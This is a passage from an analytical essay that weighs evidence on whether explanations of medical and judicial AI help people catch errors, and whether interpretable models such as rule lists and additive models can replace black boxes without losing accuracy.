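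This was an online survey, and clinicians might respond differently on a ward. The participants also treat patients rather than interpret X-rays for a living, so radiologists might have read the heatmaps better. But hospitals often give AI ratings to clinicians like these. Jabbour recommends that researchers look for biased behaviour before anyone deploys a model. Researchers could have found the pneumonia bias without heatmaps by comparing the model's ratings with the true diagnoses in patients over and under 80.

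### What radiologists gained from heatmaps

Defenders of explanations often cite a more encouraging result from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner et al., 2024). In this study, 113 US radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed at least one. Every radiologist saw an AI score for each image, and a random half also saw a heatmap. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 79.1% with the score alone and 83.8% with both.

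The radiologists did not find more lesions with the heatmaps. Both groups detected 90.4% of them, so the whole gain came from fewer false alarms on healthy patients. Radiologists with heatmaps followed more of the AI's right outputs (82.1%, compared with 72.4%), but they rejected fewer of its wrong ones (50.8%, compared with 57.7%). The AI's published error rates imply that it was wrong on five of the 50 images, so ordinary accuracy works out as follows:

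with heatmaps = 0.9 × 82.1% + 0.1 × 50.8% ≈ 79%

without heatmaps = 0.9 × 72.4% + 0.1 × 57.7% ≈ 71%

Five wrong images are too few to prove that the heatmaps made radiologists worse at catching errors. They also don't show that the heatmaps made radiologists better at it, although the claim of improvement in the paper's discussion section covers participants in general. That claim is true only of the paper's other experiment, in which 48 Siemens factory workers inspected images of circuit boards. Workers with heatmaps rejected 97% of the AI's wrong outputs, compared with 86% for workers without them. A worker can look at the highlighted spot and see whether a component is missing. The radiologists probably didn't benefit in the same way because it is harder to identify a faint shadow on a lung by looking again.

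The two medical experiments therefore conflict less than their headline results suggest. Heatmaps from accurate models helped in both, by 1.5 points in Jabbour's experiment and 4.7 in Senoner's. The gain may have been larger in Senoner's because a heatmap can point to a lesion, whereas Jabbour's participants had to weigh three diagnoses against a whole patient record. Senoner and colleagues suggest that Jabbour's participants may also have trusted the AI less because they saw systematically biased explanations.

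The experiments differ most in the errors they tested. Senoner's AI made a few ordinary mistakes, while Jabbour's biased models were consistently wrong about a whole type of patient. A hospital with an accurate model can reasonably expect a modest benefit from heatmaps, but neither experiment suggests that heatmaps would help its doctors notice a bad model.

Even the modest benefit does not always appear. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with a saliency map as well, but the gain from adding the map was too small to distinguish from chance. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping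 Tool* (2025), participants diagnosed genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. They found the AI and its explanations useful, especially when these agreed with their own reasoning, but their diagnoses hardly improved.

Some experiments could not have detected a safety problem. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports that explanations made participants more accurate, but acknowledges that all the advice they received was correct. Anything that made participants follow the advice more often would therefore have improved their accuracy.

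Some evidence suggests that explanations can help even when the AI is wrong. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* (2025) tested members of the public on radiology reports. People who had been wrong at first sometimes switched to the right answer after seeing an explanation of a wrong AI prediction, apparently because it made them think again. Doctors usually start with a better answer, so rethinking it is less likely to help them and more likely to introduce a mistake.

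### Explanations from language models

A language model can give its reasons in words, which ought to be easier to check than a coloured patch. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested 101 US radiologists on 20 real cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. Some worked alone. The others saw one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, now an old model: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 points higher than those working alone and 7.2 points higher than those given a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

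Some of this gain came from better advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its own accuracy from 75% to 80%. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted statistically for whether the advice was correct, but it had no significant advantage in cases where the advice was equally good in all three formats.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot the model's errors. Their figures support this only when the reasoning is compared with the list of five diagnoses. The table below shows how often people went along with wrong outputs in this experiment and in the two by Senoner and colleagues.

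| People and type of explanation | Followed wrong outputs without it | Followed wrong outputs with it |
|---|---|---|
| Factory workers, heatmap | 14% | 3% |
| Radiologists, heatmap | 42% | 49% |
| Radiologists, step-by-step reasoning | 25–31% | 30% |
| Radiologists, list of five diagnoses | 25–31% | 63–80% |

The language-model figures are rough, since GPT-4 got only four to seven of the 20 cases wrong, depending on the format. The ranges separate cases in which its explanation was correct from cases in which it was not. Another result from the study also casts doubt on how closely radiologists checked the reasoning. They followed a correct diagnosis about as often when the reasoning contained errors (94%) as when it was sound (91%), though some may have noticed the errors and agreed with the diagnosis for other reasons.

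Many medical chatbots cite sources, with or without an explanation of their answers. A citation gives the doctor something to check, though it does not describe how the model reached its answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built an assistant that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports before it answers. They tested it on 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries. Each doctor answered 16 questions alone, then saw the assistant's answer with its citations, judged whether the citations supported it, and could revise their own answer. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

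In 48 cases, the doctor was right at first and the assistant was wrong. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the citations supported the assistant's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. Believing that a citation supported the assistant's answer helped when the assistant was right and the doctor had been wrong. Doctors then switched to the right answer in 77% of the cases where they thought a citation supported it, and in 34% of those where they thought none did.

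These comparisons do not prove that the citations changed the doctors' minds, because the researchers did not assign supportive and unsupportive citations at random. A doctor who already found the wrong answer plausible may have read its sources more generously. Checking the sources seemed to protect doctors from wrong answers with poor citations, but it did not protect them from the more dangerous wrong answers, whose citations were convincing.

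An earlier study had a similar result. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), Umerenkov and colleagues found that explanations from a language model made doctors more likely to agree with the diagnoses they saw, although the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

### The critics' case

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) argue in *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care* that post-hoc explanations rationalise a prediction and may not give its actual causes. The black box still makes the decision, and the user gains what they call "ersatz understanding", or "the false impression that we understand it better" (quoted in HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*). On this view, a bad explanation is worse than none, because a doctor who knows that a score is unexplained may stay on guard.

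The experiments support part of this argument. Radiologists followed correct advice just as readily when its reasoning was faulty, so they cannot have gained much understanding from the reasoning. But Jabbour's clinicians did slightly better when the biased models provided heatmaps than when they didn't, which is evidence against the claim that explanations generally give doctors a false sense of security.

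Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that even with a perfectly faithful heatmap, a doctor would still have to guess which feature of the highlighted region the model used. Suppose a model predicts heart failure and the map highlights the area around the heart. A cardiologist may assume that the model detected an enlarged heart, when it might have detected a pacemaker. People tend to assume that the model used whatever they would have looked for themselves, so they can mistake a shortcut for sound medical reasoning.

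This argument explains how a doctor could miss a shortcut near the diseased organ. It does not fully explain Jabbour's result, because the clinicians followed the model even though bone density is not a sensible reason to diagnose pneumonia. They may have ignored the heatmaps or not known how to read them. In either case, a clearer picture of the model's behaviour would not have been enough for them to catch its mistakes.

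### The defence, claim by claim

Hatherley and colleagues accept that post-hoc explanations only approximate what a model does, but argue that doctors can still benefit from them. They point out that human experts' explanations often don't match the mental process behind a judgement either, yet doctors rely on them with confidence. Because human explanations can also be biased and encourage overconfidence, Hatherley and colleagues ask why critics hold machines to a higher standard.

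This is a fair reply to anyone who would reject an explanation merely because it is incomplete, but it helps less with catching errors. If a colleague's reasons sound odd, a doctor can question them, and the colleague can examine the patient again and change their mind. A heatmap can't answer questions or reconsider the case. The comparison with a colleague fits language models better because they can answer questions, though their answers may be no more faithful than the original explanation. Doctors also learn over the years which colleagues to trust about what, and they have no such history with a newly installed model.

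The defence is right that explanations can make doctors more accurate. The main evidence is the 4.7-point gain in Senoner's study, and Jabbour's results with accurate models and Spitzer's with step-by-step reasoning also support the claim. Hatherley and colleagues also say that saliency maps helped because experts became more likely to overrule the AI when it was wrong. They quote a general statement from Senoner's paper, but the radiologists in that study overruled fewer wrong outputs with the maps than without them. Their claim about medicine therefore relies on a result from circuit boards.

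They also cite research outside this group of studies in which explanations reduced overreliance, and acknowledge other experiments in which explanations increased automation bias or made teams perform worse. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a scoping review, also found both positive and negative effects of explanations and uncertainty displays. So explanations can help people reject errors under some conditions, but nobody can yet reliably identify those conditions.

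Hatherley and colleagues also claim that explanations can give doctors what they call functional understanding, the ability to predict how a model's output would change if its inputs changed. In an experiment by Wang and Yin, people who saw explanations became better at this. Hatherley and colleagues infer that doctors with this ability can better judge how much weight an output deserves. That is reasonable for fairly simple models, but Bilodeau and colleagues proved that SHAP values cannot guarantee correct predictions of this kind for complex ones. Understanding also has to change what people do. Jabbour's clinicians still followed the biased model when they could see that it was relying on the wrong thing.

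The defence is that doctors can justify their own decisions to use a system by combining explanations with information about who built it, how they tested it and where it is known to fail. It is not that an explanation alone can justify an output. The test results seem to provide most of the justification. For example, a doctor who knows that a model is unreliable for patients over 80 has a good reason to discount its rating, with or without a heatmap.

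A recent trial suggests that information about reliability does change behaviour. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained serious planted errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. These ratings were based on the average of three other language models' assessments. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the group that saw only the recommendations. The traffic light showed doctors which answers to check but gave no reasons. It would presumably fail on mistakes that all the models share.

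Hatherley and colleagues argue that careful design can reduce overreliance. They suggest making doctors wait 30 seconds or record their own judgement before they see the AI's, or showing several recommendations instead of one. The doctors in Chanda's study did record their own answers first, but they still gave up a right answer in about a third of the cases where the assistant wrongly contradicted it. Recording answers first may still have helped, since the study had no group that saw the advice first for comparison. Showing several recommendations looks riskier. Spitzer's radiologists followed wrong advice most often when they had a list of five diagnoses, perhaps because a long list seems complete and discourages people from looking for other diagnoses.

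### Trust in explained court rulings

Judges might use explanations to catch a wrong risk score, but the trials in Dane County and Utah tested scores and recommendations, not explanations of them. Research on explanations in court has looked at the people who receive the rulings. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* (2026), a press release, describes a study by University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin in which 859 UK adults imagined that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some read how the AI worked, some read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest read no explanation.

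On a seven-point scale, people's confidence that the process was reliable averaged 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Their emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60, and their intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 with the general explanation and to 4.33 with the one about the recommendation. The researchers attribute 61–72% of the link between explanations and trust to people feeling respected by the court.

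Respect matters in court, and a person who has lost a case is entitled to hear why. But the press release does not describe a comparison between sound and faulty rulings, so the results cannot show whether the extra trust was deserved. An explanation with no real content might have raised trust nearly as much. Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment by Eiband and colleagues, outside the courts, in which placebo explanations that gave no insight into a recommendation produced similar trust to real ones.

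Trust is deserved if it rises more for sound rulings than for faulty ones. Suppose that courts make 1,000 unfavourable rulings with the help of AI, that 100 of them are wrong, and that half of the losing parties appeal, whether the ruling is right or wrong. Fifty wrong rulings then reach a higher court. If explanations reduce the appeal rate to 40% for everyone, only 40 do, and ten more people are left with a wrong ruling while surveys show more trust in the courts. Good explanations would reduce appeals against the 900 sound rulings and increase appeals against the 100 wrong ones. Researchers could test whether explanations do this by planting errors in some of the imaginary rulings, as Jabbour did with the models.

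*Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* gives two reasons for letting people contest a ruling, which are to correct errors and to respect their dignity. It also asks how faithful a court's explanation must be to the real reasons for the ruling. An unfaithful explanation can still make someone feel respected, but it is a poor guide to correcting errors. Hatherley and colleagues give the example of a manager who rejects a proposal for lack of money when the real reason is fear for the manager's own role. Lack of money may be a good justification, but finding the money would not change the decision. Similarly, a defendant who is told that a high risk score rests on missed court dates might spend an appeal proving that one of those dates was a clerical error. If the score depended mostly on age, the correction would barely change it.

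## Can interpretable models replace black boxes without losing accuracy?

Explanations of black boxes are often unfaithful and rarely help people catch mistakes, so a hospital or court might do better with a model that people can read. Rudin proposes a rule that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs just as well. Companies that sold a black box anyway would be accountable for it, and Rudin suggests that the sale could count as false advertising.

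The rule is convincing only where good interpretable models exist. For tables of patient or defendant records, these models have usually been nearly as accurate as the best black boxes, although the newest black boxes are gaining a lead on general benchmarks. The case for the rule is much weaker for images and free text.

### Why a simple model might exist

Rudin accepts that interpretable models take more work to build, but argues that in high-stakes decisions this work costs less than a flawed model. The work can also improve accuracy. When Rudin's team predicted failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms it tried differed in accuracy by at most 1% on the same data. The team gained more by examining its models, correcting the data faults and false assumptions it found, and retraining.

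Rudin's reason for expecting a good simple model is that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 film in which four characters describe the same crimes in different ways. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as every model f, within some class of models, for which:

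error(f) ≤ lowest error + θ

If the best model misclassifies 33% of defendants and θ is one percentage point, the set contains every model that misclassifies at most 34%. A larger and more varied set is more likely to contain a model that a person can understand.

This makes a simple model likely but not certain. Semenova and her co-authors can prove that one exists only under assumptions about how closely simple functions can approximate complex ones, and a hospital would not know in advance whether its data meet them. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends running several very different algorithms on the data as an easy check. If they perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large and a search for a simple model is worth the effort.

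By the same argument, two models can be equally accurate overall but disagree about a particular defendant. This is awkward for courts, because there is no reason in the data to prefer either model. The problem arises whether or not the models are interpretable.

### A rule list for Broward County

CORELS is a program that learns short lists of if-then rules. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, used it on the Broward County data that ProPublica had collected, and it produced this model:

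1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

For a hypothetical 22-year-old man with two earlier offences, the first rule does not apply but the second does, so the model predicts an arrest. If one of those offences was actually committed by another man with the same name, only the last rule applies and the prediction changes. His lawyer can show this in court without an expert, which Glenn Rodríguez could not do with his COMPAS form.

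CORELS looks for the list that minimises this sum:

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ at 0.005, an extra rule has to correct at least half a percent of the cases to be worth adding. There are too many possible lists to try them all, so the program builds lists rule by rule. For each unfinished list, it calculates the lowest sum that any completed version could reach. If it has already found a list with a lower sum, it discards the unfinished one and every list that would start with it. By the end, it has proved that no other list made from the same set of conditions has a lower sum on the training data.

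On defendants outside the training data, the rule lists were right 66.5% of the time and COMPAS 66.0%, a difference that chance could easily explain. More complex methods, including random forests (which combine many decision trees), did no better. This is strong evidence for Rudin's rule in a case where it would matter. It may also explain why the market has not replaced COMPAS, since developers can't charge much for a model with three rules and a default prediction. Rudin suggests paying them a lump sum and publishing the model.

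Anyone who reads the list can also object to its rules. It flags a 19-year-old man with a clean record but not a 19-year-old woman with three earlier offences. Like COMPAS, it wrongly flags Black defendants far more often than White defendants, partly because the Black defendants in the data had longer records (4.4 earlier crimes on average, compared with 2.6 for White defendants). Angelino and colleagues claim only that people can debate the list's fairness more easily, not that the list is fair.

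The list also gives only a yes or no. Rudin describes another model, for people leaving prison, that adds up points and converts the total into a risk. A 22-year-old with two earlier arrests, neither for breaking a local ordinance, gets one point for his age and one for his record. His two points mean a 73.1% chance of arrest within three years, while one point would mean 50%.

### The asthma curve

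Additive models can capture more detail than a short rule list. The three-parameter sepsis formula from earlier adds 0.03 to z for every year of age, whether the patient is 30 or 90. An additive model replaces these fixed steps with curves:

z = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(heart rate) + …

The computer learns each curve from the data, and people can print the curves as graphs. Because the model only adds the terms together, the graph for age shows exactly how much age contributes to any patient's z. A more accurate version adds terms for pairs of inputs, such as age and cancer, and people can view these terms as coloured grids.

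In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) trained an interpretable model on pneumonia patients' records to predict which patients would die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk patients at home. One of the model's graphs showed that having asthma lowered the predicted risk.

Pneumonia patients with asthma really did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked so well. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 20% of asthma patients die if they stay at home and 5% die if they go to intensive care. If nearly all of them go to intensive care, the records show a death rate of about 5%, and a model that predicts 5% is accurate. But if a hospital sends asthma patients home because of that prediction, 20% of them will die.

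Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would not reveal the danger, because the asthma patients in those records also received intensive care. Correcting the asthma curve would probably make the model look slightly less accurate on those records.

Researchers had first found this pattern in the 1990s, when a rule-learning program produced it as an explicit rule. The most accurate models in that project were neural networks, but the team decided against using them on patients. It could have corrected the asthma problem, for instance by removing that input, but it was more worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. There might have been one for pregnant women, for example, who perhaps also received unusually aggressive treatment. The team chose logistic regression, although on one of its two datasets this meant accepting an AUC of 0.77 instead of 0.86.

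By 2015 the choice between interpretable models and black boxes was easier. Caruana and colleagues compared several methods on the project's other dataset, of 14,199 patients, and on a much larger one about hospital readmission within 30 days.

| Model | AUC, death from pneumonia | AUC, return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |
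| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

A researcher can find the asthma pattern in a black box by changing "asthma" from yes to no and checking how the predicted risk changes, but they have to think of asthma first. The pneumonia model with pairs had 56 terms, few enough for a doctor to look through them all. Caruana and colleagues noticed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and suspected the same cause.

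People can also edit the curves. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes how to flatten the asthma term in a pneumonia model, so that asthma neither raises nor lowers the predicted risk, and how to smooth out a jump in risk around age 86. These edits depend on human judgement. The flattened asthma term may still be too low, because asthma patients would probably be at higher risk than others if they didn't receive intensive care, and the records cannot show how much higher.

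### Tables of patient and defendant records

Other comparisons on tabular data mostly agreed with Caruana's. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) tested additive models on ten datasets, including medical and criminal justice records, and found the best about as accurate as random forests and boosted trees. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common alternatives on twenty datasets and also argued against a strict trade-off. Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging interpretable machine learning in intensive care*, found that interpretable models of intensive care records lost 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of AUC, even when they used only 2.2% of the available patient data.

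A larger benchmark is less favourable to interpretable models. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) tested 16 kinds of model on 51 datasets from many fields. They rated the models with the Elo system from chess, in which a model with a 400-point lead is expected to win ten times for every loss. One of the models was the Explainable Boosting Machine, a widely used additive model that includes interactions between pairs of variables.

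| Model | Elo rating | How much lower the best method's error was, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 1569 | 6.4% |
| Explainable Boosting Machine | 1292 | 14.4% |
| Linear or logistic regression | 919 | 30.6% |

By these ratings, the leader would beat the additive model on about 83% of datasets. The last column is a better guide to the size of the loss. If the additive model's AUC is 0.80, its error is 0.20, and reducing that error by 14.4% gives an AUC of about 0.83. The loss is modest, but some hospitals would not want to accept it.

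Black boxes have improved since then. The new leaders are tabular foundation models, neural networks that a developer trains once, often on huge numbers of artificial tables. The user gives the network labelled past cases together with the new case, and it makes a prediction without further training (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, *TabAbax*, 2026). *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports a TabArena rating of 1910 for its strongest version. By November 2026 a model called LimiX-2 had reached 1998, according to *Seldon TFM family* (2026). Ratings shift as new models enter, so subtracting 1292 from 1998 does not give a reliable measure of the gap, but it has very probably grown.

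Rudin's claim that algorithms perform about equally well on data in tables therefore needs qualifying. Elo ratings count wins regardless of margin, and TabArena tests models on cases drawn at random from the same source as the training data. A hospital also needs to know how well a model will perform next year, or on patients from another town. In courts, the newer models may add little accuracy, because every method in the CORELS comparison reached roughly the same level. Additive models that include only pairwise interactions are at a disadvantage when three or more facts matter only in combination, as when two drugs are dangerous together only for patients with weak kidneys.

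If regulators applied Rudin's rule literally, it would still allow a black box that was only slightly more accurate than the best interpretable model. To prevent this, they would have to set a tolerance, like θ in the definition of the Rashomon set. A loss of 0.2 to 0.9 points looks small compared with the ten-point range in the second Epic sepsis model's AUC across four health systems, so a tolerance of about one point would be reasonable for many hospital scores.

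### Images, signals and free text

An additive model of an X-ray would need a curve for every pixel, and a single pixel means nothing to a radiologist. Rudin agrees that deep learning has brought large gains for images, but argues that developers can build some interpretability into neural networks.

Rudin's main example is a prototype network for identifying birds. During training, it selects small parts of the training images as prototypes, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow. To classify a new photograph, it measures how closely parts of the photograph resemble each prototype, adds up the weighted similarities for each species, and chooses the species with the highest total. The user sees the matching parts side by side, and these similarities determine the answer, unlike a saliency map made afterwards. She reports that such networks were about as accurate as the black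 boxes they were built from.

Models that compare patches of an image with prototypes from earlier cases are only partly interpretable, because a deep network still calculates the similarities. A radiologist could see that a patch of lung resembled one from an earlier pneumonia case, but not whether the resemblance came from the disease or the scanner's contrast. Rudin writes that an interpretable model would have exposed the shortcuts that Zech and colleagues found in their X-ray networks. A prototype showing a metal marker would have looked suspicious, but most regions of those X-rays were enough to identify the hospital, so a network could have chosen ordinary-looking patches of lung and still have recognised the hospital from them.

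For signals such as brain recordings, researchers can sometimes reduce the data to a few meaningful measurements and then use a simple model. Rudin cites work that applied this approach to electrical activity across the brain to study vulnerability to depression. The approach works only if the measurements keep the information needed for the prediction.

For free text, the nearest equivalent is Leonelli's proposal to use a language model to extract the facts and a Bayesian network to reason from them. If the extracted facts contradicted each other, the network would also make the language model reread the text, but a wrong fact that was consistent with the others would go undetected. The prediction would also lose any other information the language model might have picked up from the text.

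### Readable models can mislead too

Some models that count as interpretable are hard to read. In *BAM*, Koike (2026) argues that the grids for pairs of inputs in popular additive models are so irregular that practitioners cannot check them against what they know. Koike's alternative limits each grid to a single smooth hill. On six datasets, it was about as accurate as additive models without pairs and nearly as accurate as additive models with pairs. So even among interpretable models, making a model easier to read can make it less accurate.

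*No silver bullet* objects that "interpretable model" has no rigorous definition and that such models also need explaining. In the CORELS list, for example, a 30-year-old man with five earlier offences fails the first two rules and meets the third, so a judge might think his age and sex contributed to the result. They did not, because the list flags everyone with more than three earlier offences. Seeing this takes a moment's thought with three rules and would take much longer with thirty.

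People may also mistake a curve for a fact about the world. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) points out that additive models can predict about equally well while their graphs look quite different. A doctor who sees only one of these graphs could easily mistake its bumps for medical knowledge. The asthma curve described the records correctly but was still misleading. It caused no harm because doctors already knew that asthma is dangerous in pneumonia, but they might well have believed an equally misleading curve for a less familiar condition.

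This is one way people could come to trust a readable model too much. The experiments with heatmaps give some reason to worry, but they tested explanations of black boxes, and a readable model has the advantage that people can see what it leaves out. A judge with the CORELS list can see that it, like COMPAS, ignores the seriousness of the current charge. It is less clear whether judges would then make the right allowance for the charge.

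### Could a preference for readable models harm patients?

In medicine, a less accurate model can lead to deaths. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* says that interpretable models cannot adequately handle many real problems, and cites an argument that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best results on average, even if it is opaque. The philosopher Alex London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is good evidence of benefits that make up for the lost accuracy.

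In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (2022), Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard argue that always preferring the most accurate model could itself be a lethal prejudice. An accurate output helps a patient only if someone acts on it, and research on "algorithm aversion" has found that experts often reject good advice from algorithms, especially when the algorithms seem opaque. Suppose that a black box detects 85 of 100 cases and doctors act on 60% of its correct alerts, while an interpretable model detects 80 and doctors act on 70%. Then 51 patients get treatment with the black box and 56 with the interpretable model. (Hatherley later co-wrote the defence of post-hoc explanations.)

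The argument is sound, but it depends on the invented figures of 60% and 70%. Hatherley and colleagues do not cite a trial in which patients did better with a less accurate but more interpretable model. They add that designers should take clinicians' preference for interpretable systems into account even if it is only a prejudice, because clinicians may refuse to use anything else. That is sensible advice for designers today, but a hospital might do better to change its doctors' minds by showing them that black-box systems perform well in tests. Patients may not share the preference. Hatherley and colleagues mention a study of citizens' juries in which people were less inclined to put interpretability before accuracy in healthcare than in other settings.

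They accept that black boxes could bring large benefits to medicine and object only to giving accuracy priority in every case. London's charge is also conditional, so the two sides mainly disagree about who has to produce the evidence. The question hardly matters for COMPAS, because Broward County would have lost no measurable accuracy by switching to the rule list.

Rudin's weaker proposal would provide some of the missing evidence for other systems. Anyone who introduces a black box would have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A hospital could then see whether using an interpretable model would lose half a point of AUC or five. But vendors would have little reason to try hard with the interpretable model, and Rudin says even academic researchers tend to tune their rivals' methods badly. It would be safer to have an independent team build the interpretable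 model and test both models on the hospital's own patients.

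## Is a well-tested model acceptable without an explanation?

For X-rays and other images, a hospital may have no interpretable model that performs as well as the best black box. It then has to rely on tests alone or do without the black box. Some philosophers argue that good tests are enough, because medicine has long used treatments that worked for unknown reasons. Their argument is strong for hospitals that do all the testing, but many do only part of it, and the argument is much weaker in court.

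### The argument from reliability

In 2019 Alex London made the best-known case for accepting a well-tested model without an explanation. As Hatherley and colleagues recount, he points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. He adds that a plausible theory can do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials later showed that the theory was false.

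*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) develops a similar idea into a theory called computational reliabilism. It holds that people are justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that usually gives trustworthy results. The paper's example is a program that calculates chemotherapy doses. Staff who cannot follow the calculation may still believe a dose is right, because the program is reliable. Evidence of reliability includes comparisons with known solutions and experimental data, checks that the results are not an artefact of the model, a history of successful use, and the judgement of experts.

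The full argument for using a black box has four premises:

1. If a process is reliable for a task, people are justified in believing its results for that task, even if nobody can follow the process.
2. Tests can show that a black-box model is reliable for a task.
3. This model has passed such tests for patients like these.
4. A doctor who is justified in believing an output may act on it.

If all four are true, the doctor may act on the output without an explanation.

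Durán and Jongsma themselves deny that believing a prediction is enough to justify acting on it. Suppose a model predicts that a premature baby is likely to develop sepsis. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups believe the prediction and put safety first, so someone still has to weigh the risks. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of this convincing but still see reasons for fear, starting with the same gap between belief and action. But an explanation of the prediction would not settle what to do either, so this objection is not specific to black boxes.

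Reliability also comes in degrees. Durán and Jongsma formally define a reliable system as one whose next results are more likely to be trustworthy than those of a system that has merely been lucky so far, but they don't set a minimum likelihood. When the second Epic sepsis model flags a patient at Michigan, its record justifies believing that the patient's chance of sepsis is about 13% instead of the average 4%, but not that the patient has sepsis.

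Durán and Jongsma doubt that explanations can replace testing. If a second program explains the black box, people need a reason to trust the second program, which may be just as opaque. This is a good objection to post-hoc explanations, but it doesn't apply to interpretable models, because people can read the actual calculation. They also suggest that insisting on interpretable models might defeat the purpose of using AI, but this is doubtful for tables of patient records, where interpretable models are usually almost as accurate as black boxes.

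### Unknown causes and missing reasons

Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications and found no consensus and no trend towards one. They extend London's comparison from drugs to diagnoses, including those of idiopathic diseases, whose cause is unknown, and diagnoses by exclusion, which a doctor reaches by ruling out the alternatives. They cite an estimate that up to two-thirds of patients get no biomedical explanation for at least one symptom. Yet they found no one in the literature worrying about whether such patients can give informed consent to treatment, and they suspect a double standard. They also note that about half of the recommendations in clinical guidelines rest on expert opinion alone, which in their view makes guidelines "black boxes in their own right".

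The comparison works well for consent, since a patient choosing a treatment mainly needs to know its benefits and risks. It fails as a general defence of black boxes, because not knowing what causes a disease is different from not knowing why someone diagnosed it. A doctor who diagnoses by exclusion can list the diseases they ruled out and the tests they used, and if one of those tests was faulty, the patient can ask for it to be repeated. Nobody can produce such a list for a black box's diagnosis, even if doctors fully understand the disease. Doctors can at least read a guideline based on expert opinion and see when its advice doesn't suit a patient.

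Critics quoted in the review also object to the comparison with drugs. A drug's effects usually carry over from a trial to ordinary hospitals, but a model may fail at another hospital in the same city. One model for diabetic eye disease did better than specialists during development, but at a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting produced many images that it could not grade.

Blackman and Veerapen reply that such failures reflect the quality of the model and its training data, and that doctors can compare their own patient with the people in that data, as they would with a drug trial. Doctors can do this only if the vendor describes the data, and it only helps with differences they think to check, which would probably include age but not lighting. An explanation would not have fixed the lighting, but a short test at the hospital would have revealed the problem.

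### What a good average can hide

A model can be reliable on average and still be unreliable for some patients. Suppose a hospital tests a yes-or-no model on 1,000 patients, 50 of whom belong to a minority group:

majority: 950 × 92% = 874 right

minority: 50 × 52% = 26 right

overall: 900 of 1,000 = 90% right

The model is 90% accurate across all the hospital's patients, but only about as accurate as a coin toss for those in the minority. Testing each group separately would expose this if the groups are large enough. With only 50 minority patients, the model's accuracy for that group could plausibly be between 38% and 66%, and with five, the test would reveal almost nothing. Someone also has to think of testing that group. An explanation might suggest which group to check, but it isn't essential. Obermeyer and colleagues found the racial bias in the healthcare cost model by comparing its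 scores with patients' health.

Test results also go out of date. A model's performance may drift when a hospital buys a new scanner, changes its treatments or starts to receive different patients, and an earlier test can't show whether this has happened.

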